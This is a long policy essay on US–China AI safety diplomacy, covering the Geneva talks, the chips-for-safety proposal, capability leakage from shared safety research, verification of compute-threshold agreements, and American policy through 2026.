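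It is harder to infer bad faith from this. A government acts in bad faith when it makes promises it does not mean to keep, or pretends to want one thing while pursuing another. The Americans asked for no promises in Geneva, so the meeting could not show whether China would keep one. Beijing hardly concealed its interest in the export controls, since it announced afterwards that it had brought them up at the talks.

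Poor preparation explains much of what went wrong. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the think tank's China center and formerly worked on China in government, calls the meeting "shambolic". He says the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda because diplomats had not done the groundwork. China-US Focus reported months of preparation in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), but the two sides could have been in contact for months without agreeing on an agenda. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer also concludes that each side expected a different conversation.

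The American terms can't have helped. Washington had said publicly that the subject Beijing cared about most was not negotiable and that there would be no technical collaboration. This gave a Chinese ministry little reason to send its best engineers instead of someone who could restate its position.

But preparation does not explain why the Chinese delegation said so little about runaway AI. Sullivan thinks they found the subject abstract, because Beijing was more interested in using AI in industry than in building systems that match humans at everything. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, is not persuaded. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and that China is not behind the United States by strategic choice. If he is right, the delegation may have understood the danger better than it let on, though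 it could still have sincerely thought that chips mattered more.

Chinese accounts of Geneva blame the United States. Chinese experts said their country was open to cooperation but American "hegemony" was undermining it, according to Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024). State media would be expected to report this, so the views that Geopolitechs has collected from Chinese participants in unofficial talks are more useful. Some ask why a country without a basic federal law on AI should lead the discussion of AI safety. Others think Washington proposes guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is large. Someone who believes this would conclude that the Americans in Geneva were asking China to help protect their lead while refusing to discuss how they maintained it.

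Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's security-studies centre, criticises both sides in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing, despite calling for technical talks, had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the dialogue due to resume in 2026. If Beijing still had not done so more than two years after Geneva, American negotiators can fairly ask what it wants from a safety dialogue apart from chips.

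Chinese officials also doubt that Washington keeps its word. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese observers fear Congress or the next president would undo any agreement. That fear gained some support after Lima, when Sullivan urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue and, by his account, it did not seem particularly interested. McGuire himself says the Chinese government has long sought such a dialogue.

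The nuclear statement is the best evidence against the claim that Beijing will cooperate on AI safety only in exchange for chips. Xi complained about the export controls in Lima too, and Biden defended them and offered no concessions, but China still agreed to the statement.

McGuire answers that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one". He argues that neither government wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so neither gave anything up, whereas both expect AI to give them an advantage in every other military use. He also thinks China is far less likely to accept an agreement that constrains its AI development. This is mostly convincing. The year of bargaining and the difference with Russia suggest that the statement was a diplomatic concession, but China gave up no capability. The statement shows that Beijing will sometimes agree to a safety measure without getting chips in return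 but, like the Bletchley Declaration, not how it would respond to limits on its models.

A survey by Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, offers some support for McGuire's view. He asked seven former US officials with experience of talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI safety dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. Six participants in unofficial talks were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups were tiny and drawn largely from Kimmel's own contacts.

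After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent reported an understanding on military AI that would extend human control well beyond nuclear weapons. However, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the official Chinese news agency reported only that Xi had spoken of keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. It is still too vague to count as evidence against McGuire's argument.

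McGuire's comparison with arms control is stronger than his use of Geneva, because it draws on decades of Chinese behaviour rather than one day of talks. Kimmel also sees a parallel, because China appears to be racing for nuclear parity to avoid negotiating from behind. But the comparison also raises a problem for McGuire's own remedy. China has always had far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States, and this has not made it keen on arms control, so it is unclear why being further behind in AI would make it keen on AI agreements. McGuire replies that Beijing would come to fear American AI enough to want even modest limits on it. That is possible, but China's nuclear record is evidence against it.

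The missile crisis is also an imperfect precedent. Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and McGuire's colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, pointed out to The Wire China that the superpowers had backed the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1956, six years before the crisis. McGuire could object that the agency, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was meant to restrain other countries, and that the superpowers did not limit their own weapons until they had been badly frightened. But the danger he thinks Washington and Beijing share, a terrorist with a powerful model, also comes from third parties, so the agency may be a better guide than the crisis to what the two governments could agree on first.

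China did bring up technology restrictions in Geneva, as de la Bruyère and Picarsic had predicted, but there was no deal for it to break. They describe Chinese entities stealing reactor designs from the American company Westinghouse during a joint nuclear programme, which is a warning against joint engineering, and the Americans had already ruled that out. Their example of China's silence at the start of the pandemic is more worrying, because a channel for reporting AI accidents is useless if a government won't pass on bad news. Kimmel recalls that during the 2023 spy balloon incident the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call.

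Kimmel also faults the wording of a 2015 agreement in which the two governments promised not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent. A more specific promise, such as one to report a particular kind of accident within a day, would make a breach easier to recognise, though verification would still be difficult.

### Chips for safety

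Under the proposed bargain known as "chips for safety", the United States would ease its export controls and China would commit to stronger safety measures. Washington rejected the idea in 2024, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks it should do so again. He still favours talks, so opposing this bargain does not have to mean opposing diplomacy.

The bargain is unequal because China could abandon its promise at any time and keep using the chips, and outsiders might not find out. McGuire points out that Washington would also have to hope that Beijing did not turn its new computing power against the United States. Anthropic, which supports tighter controls, has a different objection. It argued in a May 2026 memo, according to Domino Theory, that if Chinese models catch up, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release products quickly and will spend less time making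 them safe.

Mallaby is the best-known defender of loosening the controls in exchange for an agreement. He supported the controls in early 2023 but changed his mind after a book tour of China in 2026, when people in about 30 conversations surprised him by bringing up AI safety unprompted. He would not drop the controls unilaterally, but he told The Wire China that such a deal would be "a trade worth considering", because the controls had slowed China without stopping it from building powerful AI.

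In return, he wants both governments to review models before release and stop the open release of the most dangerous ones, to keep them from criminals and terrorists. He thinks other countries would have to follow, because none has a complete AI industry of its own. To those who say China can't be trusted, he replies that the United States made agreements with the Soviet Union even after Nikita Khrushchev put missiles in Cuba.

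Mallaby admits he is not certain. His own Chinese translator warned him that the Communist Party was unwilling to do much except accelerate. His friend McGuire told him that the chip shortage will hurt China more as models need more computing power, so Washington would be giving up its advantage just as it became valuable. Washington might also be making concessions for restrictions that China may want anyway, since Mallaby expects Beijing to restrict models that threaten its own networks. In return, Washington would gain a promise not to let open versions go abroad, which is worth having but is only part of what he describes.

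Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, makes a more modest point that is sometimes confused with Mallaby's. He argues that tightening the controls while accusing China of theft will make technical safety talks harder. Xiao similarly asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington could follow this advice without selling China more chips.

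The Trump administration has loosened some export controls and tightened others without asking for safety commitments in return. In January 2026, four months before the presidents agreed to talk about AI, it approved limited sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Beijing got some relief when there was no safety dialogue to exploit, and Washington gave away something it might have traded. The H200 was still the most advanced chip on offer in November 2026, when Washington tightened the controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Xiao had warned against this timing, but Xi met Trump anyway. A government that cared only about chips might have cancelled, although it might also have kept talking in the hope of getting them later.

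## Proposals to share safety research without sharing capability

Sharing safety research with China may help it compete, even though this sounds less dangerous than loosening export controls because it would provide only knowledge, not computing power. Much of what researchers know about making AI safer also makes it more useful. This leakage objection would hold even if the Chinese officials at the Geneva talks had been sincere.

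### How safety research makes AI stronger

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest example. A developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text and may answer a question with abuse, nonsense or another question. People compare pairs of its answers and pick the better one in each. The developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would rate any answer. The developer then adjusts the first model over many rounds so that its answers score higher.

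Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model safer if the raters prefer accurate answers and refusals to help build a bomb. But they also prefer answers that follow instructions and solve the problem, so the same training turns an erratic text generator into a product people will pay for. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary by Karson Elmgren, adds that RLHF can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values.

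Elmgren describes two less direct ways that sharing safety research could also share capability. A test of whether a model can help with hacking could also be used to train a model to hack. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. Those designs are no safer, and they are especially useful to developers who are short of chips, as Chinese developers are.

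Chinese developers hardly need American help with RLHF. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 paper from Peking University to illustrate how RLHF can improve both safety and capability. It also reports that American AI safety researchers have collaborated more often with researchers in China than with those in any other foreign country since 2017, though most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author. Anyone in Beijing can read published research whether or not the governments cooperate, so the objection that sharing safety research also shares capability is strongest for work that American laboratories do not publish.

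RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers will probably discover most of those secrets eventually, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, particularly if progress at the leading laboratories speeds up. This is a reasonable argument for protecting a new training method, but it has little bearing on whether to share a form for reporting accidents.

### Permissive action links

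The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which are locks that stop a nuclear weapon from detonating without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues, drawing on work by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, explain that both governments saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war. The early locks were also simple enough for the Americans to describe without revealing sensitive information about their weapons.

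Sharing with China and Pakistan went less well. RAND says that circumstances tended to favour it in both cases, but that American experts had not dealt with their counterparts there before. American policymakers also feared that if Pakistan had better control over its weapons, it would keep them at higher readiness, so that the locks would increase the danger overall.

Elmgren infers that the United States should start talking to Chinese AI experts now, so that the two sides know each other when they need to cooperate. Meetings that only restate points of agreement might be enough. The advice is easy to follow, but three countries are weak evidence for it. Governments that see a reason to cooperate are more likely to have put their experts in touch, so the earlier contact with Moscow may have partly resulted from conditions that already favored cooperation.

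The early warhead locks are a better guide to which AI safety work can be shared, because they were simple enough for an engineer to describe without describing the warhead. RLHF changes the model itself, so it cannot be handed over separately. The nearest equivalents in AI are outside the model, such as a procedure for reporting accidents or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft.

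The worry about Pakistan also applies to AI. Elmgren compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster, and he fears that China might put slightly safer but still unreliable AI into military systems. This assumes that doubts about reliability are now holding the Chinese military back. If they are, American help could do harm. But safety improvements to a commercial chatbot that millions of people already use would mostly just prevent accidents.

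### Which research leaks least

Bucknall and colleagues tried to judge the risks of cooperation separately for each kind of research, rather than treat them as one general worry. They asked whether cooperation could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity for sabotage or misuse. For example, a joint study of how AI might attack a country's digital infrastructure could reveal sensitive information, because the researchers would need to know where that infrastructure was weak.

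| Area of research | Advances AI everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals sensitive information | Allows sabotage or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

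Protocols are written procedures, such as a company's safety framework or a common definition of an AI incident. They are the best candidates for sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since governments and companies have used international standards to favour their own products.

Verification research studies how to prove claims about an AI system, such as how much computation was used to train it. Proving a developer's claim need not make the system more capable. But a dishonest partner could hide a flaw in a jointly built verification tool and later exploit it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

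Infrastructure covers shared software and computing power. A research cluster built for safety experiments could also be used to train harmful systems, while sharing general testing software such as Inspect, from Britain's AI institute, would probably transfer little capability.

Sharing evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, can also share capability. The AI safety institutes already have this problem with techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products. Tests on biological weapons raise a further problem because writing good questions takes specialist knowledge, some of which is dangerous in itself.

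Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the areas best suited to cooperation between rivals, though they do not advise against all cooperation on the other two. Their ratings rest on expert judgement rather than measurement. No area scores worse than moderate, partly because they assume that partners can avoid the sensitive parts of each one, which may be harder once a project is under way. They left the benefits for later research, so protocols could be the safest subject partly because agreeing on them changes so little.

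### Where the two governments already agree

A topic with a low risk of leakage is no use if the other side isn't interested in it. In a May 2025 paper, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for dialogue topics on which official and company documents from both countries already agree.

The researchers read 30 Chinese documents and 14 American ones line by line and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately judged how much the two countries agreed on each subject, and settled differences by discussion. "Strong" overlap meant that most or all of the passages showed the same understanding, and "moderate" meant some agreement with important differences. According to the summary of an earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), they set aside topics likely to be too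 sensitive or too closely tied to existing disputes.

Agreement was strong on only two risks, unreliable systems and users' lack of information about how a system works. It was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, among others. The countries agreed less about remedies. They had strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies and experts, but little on legal liability or on controlling access to data and computing power. From this the researchers drew four recommendations:

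- The governments should discuss tests for abilities that threaten national security, and how to keep advanced AI away from non-state actors.
- Standards bodies should discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), but only for the safety of commercial products.
- Industry groups that label AI-generated content should admit Chinese companies or set up separate talks with them.
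- Track 2 meetings should take up newer ideas, such as registering powerful models or using AI to test other AI.

The American evidence is now dated, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, and many of those came from a Biden executive order that Trump has since rescinded. Similar wording can also refer to different concerns. A Chinese state-linked testing body lists hazardous chemicals as forbidden content, in the same category as gambling and pornography, while Biden's order addressed whether AI makes a chemical weapon easier to build than it would be with the internet alone.

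Under the first recommendation, officials could agree on which dangers every developer should test for, and what result should alarm them, without showing each other any test questions. It therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues, which put tests for weapons-related abilities among the riskier subjects. Saad Siddiqui was a lead author of both papers. Labelling AI-generated content is rated well in both, because Bucknall and colleagues count it as a form of verification, but it would do little about loss of control.

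### What each side would need to see

None of these topics requires either country to limit its AI. If the governments promised limits, each would want to check that the other was keeping them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that even after a scare on the scale of the Cuban Missile Crisis, rivals might cooperate only if they could verify each other's compliance.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, works through an agreement under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computation. That amount depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they work and for how long. Biden's order used a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Suppose each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Then 30,000 chips would reach the threshold in about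 96 days:

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (30,000 × 0.4 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

Besides counting chips, a monitor would have to know how heavily they were used, how they were connected, and whether they were being used to train one large model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also divide the work among several sites and declare none of them.

Satellites can help to find large data centres, which are conspicuous and use a lot of power. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have each country run its own checks and, as in several nuclear treaties, forbid countries from interfering with each other's satellites. Looking inside the buildings is harder. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) considers a scheme to install special monitoring hardware in data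 centres and build another centre that both sides had verified. This shared centre would run calculations to check a claim without exposing the private data behind it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal tools did not yet exist, but physical inspections could often replace them. Relying on inspections makes an early agreement possible but also more intrusive, and a government worried about leakage would not want inspectors.

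On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing frontier AI development, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

### Why sceptics think checking is impossible

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object that inspectors cannot see how a model is being used, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any visible change in the building. They also argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. As evidence that controls on AI can be evaded, they cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

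They are right that the use of models is hard to inspect, because nobody has a convincing way to monitor everything people do with a model, and a trained model is easy to copy. But they also say that computing time can't be inspected, which is hard to reconcile with their proposal for strict controls on chips, including chips already in circulation and those that customers rent remotely. A government enforcing those controls would need much of the same information as an inspector. They could reply that imperfectly enforced export controls still slow China down, whereas an imperfectly enforced treaty would restrain only the United States.

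How much smuggling matters depends on the agreement. Based on the figures above, 3,000 hidden chips would take more than two and a half years to reach the threshold. Ten times as many would be a serious problem but much harder to hide.

Daley thinks verification is worth attempting, which makes his objection more troubling. An inspector checking a training run may learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national-security work. The inspected government therefore restricts access, which leaves the other side less certain and inclined to ask for more access. Better AI makes this problem worse because it can extract secrets from records that looked harmless when a government handed them over.

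Technology alone can't settle how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley recommends that experts from both sides test monitoring tools together before their governments take up fixed positions. Scientists did this for the later nuclear test ban, but it took two decades.

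Training thresholds could become obsolete long before then. Developers keep getting more from the same amount of computation, and some models improve without new training when they use more computation to answer a question. A country could keep to the agreement and still build the kind of system the threshold was meant to warn about.

Promises about military AI are even harder to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. Reuters reported that Bessent described an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen meeting. Counting chips would not show whether either country was keeping to it, and neither military is likely to let the other watch how it makes decisions.

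### What the leakage objection rules out

The United States has good reason not to share unpublished training methods, new techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, or detailed tests of whether a model can help with weapons or hacking. Giving Chinese testers access to unreleased American models would be even riskier. The two countries should not set up a shared computing cluster until both can verify what it is running.

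The objection does not justify refusing to discuss what counts as an AI incident, how to run a testing body, or how to make commercial products reliable. The United States might learn from these discussions. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while Americans were still debating how best to design it. Scientists could also work together on openly developed verification tools without committing either government to install them.

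Sharing good practice has the added advantage of needing no inspectors, because nobody has promised to limit anything. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend limiting the official dialogue to such sharing and leaving out export controls and access to American models. This would be a sensible start, but it would not satisfy Dong Ting of Tsinghua University. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, she writes that Washington takes little comfort from Chinese safety pledges that outsiders cannot check, while Beijing suspects that tests based on closed American models serve the companies that make them. She also rejects the usual advice to rebuild trust before cooperating.

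The two governments have still chosen one of the riskier subjects, test methods. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), their dialogue is to include sharing these methods, alongside the planned channel for reporting incidents. If officials exchange advice on keeping records and making results comparable, the United States will lose almost nothing, because the institute network has already published guidance on both. Methods for measuring how much a model can help a hacker would be far more valuable to Beijing.

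## The 2025 American AI Action Plan and the argument for winning first

In 2025 the Trump administration made winning the AI race the stated aim of American policy, which left little room for sharing anything with China. People who defend that aim give two reasons, which they often treat as one. The first is that safety rules would slow American companies and let China take the lead. The second is that a long lead gives the leader time to make AI safe. Safety is an obstacle to winning in the first argument and a goal of winning in the second, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

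### The Paris summit

Vice-President JD Vance announced the change in Paris on 11 February 2025, at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the subject of the first summit (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025). He added that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). He promised that American AI would remain the world's standard, be free of ideological bias and benefit workers, and that Washington would not regulate it excessively. He also advised governments to be suspicious when a dominant company asks for safety rules, because the rules may protect the company more than the public.

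Vance aimed much of this at European regulators. He did not name China, but he warned about subsidised surveillance cameras and 5G equipment from authoritarian regimes. He said that working with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", and he promised to stop adversaries from acquiring threatening AI capabilities.

Semafor's *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025) reported that the same day, more than 60 governments, including China, signed the summit's statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The signatories pledged an "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" approach to AI, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The United States had pushed to remove such language, according to a Times report reproduced by Storyfa. A spokesman for the British prime minister gave a different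 reason for refusing, saying the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal with the harder questions of national security.

The refusal is therefore weaker evidence of indifference to safety than it first appears, at least for Britain, which complained partly that the statement contained too little about danger. Signing also required almost nothing of China. Still, all three governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration 15 months earlier, and of the three, only China signed this time.

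### The Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, under the heading "Winning the Race". Its first part is about removing obstacles for American companies. For example, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when deciding how much AI funding to give that state. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), discusses China mostly in the part on diplomacy and security.

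In a passage of the Action Plan headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and others had produced too many burdensome rules and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It told the State and Commerce departments to argue in these bodies for innovation and American values, and against "authoritarian influence".

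The Action Plan also called for the Commerce Department to develop new controls on components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mostly covered whole machines. The administration would explore using location checks to find out whether advanced chips had ended up in China or another country of concern. The plan also recommended that Washington consider tariffs and other penalties if allies sold China what the United States would not.

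CAISI received several testing jobs:

- It would test leading American models, together with their developers, for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons.
- It would examine Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points.
- It would look for security flaws, hidden backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI used in the American economy.
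- It would compare American and foreign capabilities and track how widely people were adopting foreign systems.

These instructions cover what Chinese models could do to Americans, but hardly address whether a Chinese developer could keep control of its own model. Under the plan, intelligence agencies were also to collect information on foreign frontier projects, which could in principle include how carefully the developers work.

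The plan supported some safety research. The White House admitted that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood" and proposed a programme on interpretability and control, led by the Pentagon's research agency. It also wanted federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers. But the plan's recommendations on diplomacy did not include talking to Beijing about accidents or anything else.

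The plan contains a better argument for leading than any in Vance's speech. The White House wrote that because America is ahead, the risks in its frontier models "are likely to be a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. This early warning is valuable even if nobody slows down. If CAISI finds that an American model can break into a power company's network, American power companies have some months to repair their systems before a Chinese model can do the same.

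### American policy in late 2026

The plan had no legal force of its own. According to AI Law Wiki's *America's AI Action Plan*, the administration began or carried out several of the plan's 90 actions within months, partly through a December 2025 executive order on a national policy framework. CAISI now tests Chinese models. Chip policy has been less steady, since Trump allowed some H200 sales in January 2026 and his Commerce Department tightened the rules in November.

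The administration has done little on domestic safety rules. *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, described its June 2026 order on AI cybersecurity as "largely toothless" and found officials divided between those who wanted stronger safety measures and those who thought regulation would stifle innovation. Pressure on the officials grew in September, when the heads of several American AI companies backed a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow down. Asked about it the next day, Trump said America was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He also suggested that winning would help with the risks. That month he told an audience by telephone that the idea of AI taking over was a "hoax", according to Financial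 Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

By November Trump's tone was milder. Republicans had just lost both houses of Congress, as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) noted at the start of an interview broadcast on 8 November. In the interview, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" and that he could work with Democrats on them, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he ruled out any that would drop America to "a deep second position", and claimed that China had none. He was wrong about China, which has binding rules for AI services, including the requirements that TC260 writes, though how much they do for safety is debatable.

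Eleven days later he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reported. So the Action Plan's distrust of international bodies and its priority on leading both remain. The main change since 2025 is that Washington now talks to Beijing directly, which the plan neither recommended nor ruled out. Whether the remark about guardrails leads to a law depends partly on the new Congress and partly on how many months Trump thinks a given rule would take off the American lead.

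### Whether safety rules hand China the lead

The blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate that cost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). He began with the main American safety bills of the time, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar federal proposal. They required the largest developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and tell the government if the results were bad.

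Testing is the expensive part. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran such tests on public models, and Alexander guessed that they spent about $5 million and $15 million a year. Allowing for higher salaries at a large company, he estimated that testing would cost OpenAI $25 million. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People who worked at AI companies told him that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs. He allowed another 1% for outside audits and location checks on chips, which campaigners were likely to ask for next.

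He then compared this with the American advantage in computing power, which he put at ten to one. If safety rules made training 2% more expensive, the advantage would fall to about 9.8 to one. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years of progress. On that conversion, the 2% costs less than a week:

log<sub>10</sub>(1.02) × 365 to 730 days ≈ 3 to 6 days

These numbers are rough, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If GPT-6 had cost only $2.5 billion, $25 million of testing would still have been 1% of the total. If the rules together cost 10% instead of 2%, America would lose two to four weeks by the same formula. It would lose roughly four to seven months only if the rules doubled the cost of training.

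Chip sales matter far more by the same arithmetic. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If Washington allowed sales of a leading Nvidia chip then under discussion, the ratio would fall to about two. That drop from ten to two would shorten America's lead by about 8 to 17 months if it lasted long enough to change the total stock of chips. Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, also favoured selling more chips. The limited H200 sales that Trump later approved differed from those the think tank modelled, so they may have shortened the lead by less, but probably still by more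 than a few days.

Alexander also thinks some safety rules would help America compete. Security that stops a model from escaping a data centre also helps keep Chinese spies out, and SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models. Location checks would make smuggling harder, which is why the Action Plan also recommends exploring them. Modest rules now might also prevent much harsher ones after a disaster.

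His reply does not cover laws such as Colorado's AI Act, which worry him more. The act would make schools, hospitals and small firms check every year whether the AI they use discriminates. He argues that laws like this would discourage people from using AI at all, and that no advantage in chips would make up for that. He thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly worse models to work in factories, drones and public services. But this is an objection to regulating users, whereas most safety campaigners want to regulate a handful of developers.

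The more serious problem is that the proposals have changed since Alexander wrote. In November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. A larger training budget would not shorten that delay. If it held up the whole company for its full length, it would use between a quarter and three-eighths of an eight-month lead each time. The real loss should be smaller, because people and older models would keep working during the delay. Even so, defenders of Amodei's proposal have to argue that its benefits justify the delay, because they can't say the burden is too small to matter, as Alexander could about the bills of 2025.

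### How a lead could buy time

Amodei starts from the view that someone will build powerful AI whatever Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the September essay that Trump was asked about, he writes that refusing to build it would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He had long hoped to avoid both by making safety something companies compete on. In the months before the essay, he became convinced that this was not enough because progress had become too fast for work on preventing harm to keep pace. He therefore argues that developers should improve their models more slowly and use the time they gain for that work.

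An American company can slow down a little and stay in front if Chinese developers are a year behind, but if they were level with it, it would soon fall behind, and Amodei would regard a Chinese victory as a disaster of its own. This is why he supports strict chip controls as well as safety rules. Semafor summarised an earlier essay of his as arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Anthropic likewise wrote in a paper on American leadership that the present task is mostly to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

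McGuire, the former Biden official who doubts Beijing's good faith, wants a longer American lead for other reasons. He thinks that as China catches up, it will be better able to threaten the United States with AI-enabled cyberattacks and military operations, and its companies will take more of the AI market. In spring 2026 he put the gap at eight months and thought Washington could stretch it to 18 to 24 months, which he calls "an eternity in AI development", by closing the loopholes in its export controls. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others over the internet, smuggle them through third countries, or have chips made with American equipment.

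But McGuire does not say what American developers should do with the extra months. He expects the lead to improve safety mainly by frightening Beijing into negotiating. That could work even if no American company took more care with its own models, and it would not address the risk of an American company losing control of one. Amodei partly fills this gap in his essays by proposing that the leader slow down.

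### Estimates of the gap

Everything in this argument depends on the capability gap, the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

| Who | When | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 2025 | 1 to 2 years | Conversion from a tenfold advantage in computing power |
| McGuire | Spring 2026 | 8 months | None given |
| Trump | November 2026 | 1 year | None given |
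| Amodei | November 2026 | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months | A developer's judgement |

Trump gave his figure in a CBS interview, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Trump Unloads On 60 Minutes* (2026). Amodei gave his in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei's figure is slightly inconvenient for him, because a short lead leaves less room for the slowdown he wants, and that is a small reason to trust it.

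One of the two main ways to improve on a judgement of how far behind China is would be to start from chips, as Alexander did. Chips are easier to count than abilities, but the answer depends on an uncertain conversion from computing power to time, and on how much computing power China really has. McGuire writes that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year. If Chinese developers had nothing else, Alexander's conversion would put them roughly two to three years behind. They are evidently much closer than that. McGuire would attribute this to loopholes in the chip controls, and he may be right. It may also be because Chinese developers copy American methods, which stricter chip controls would not stop.

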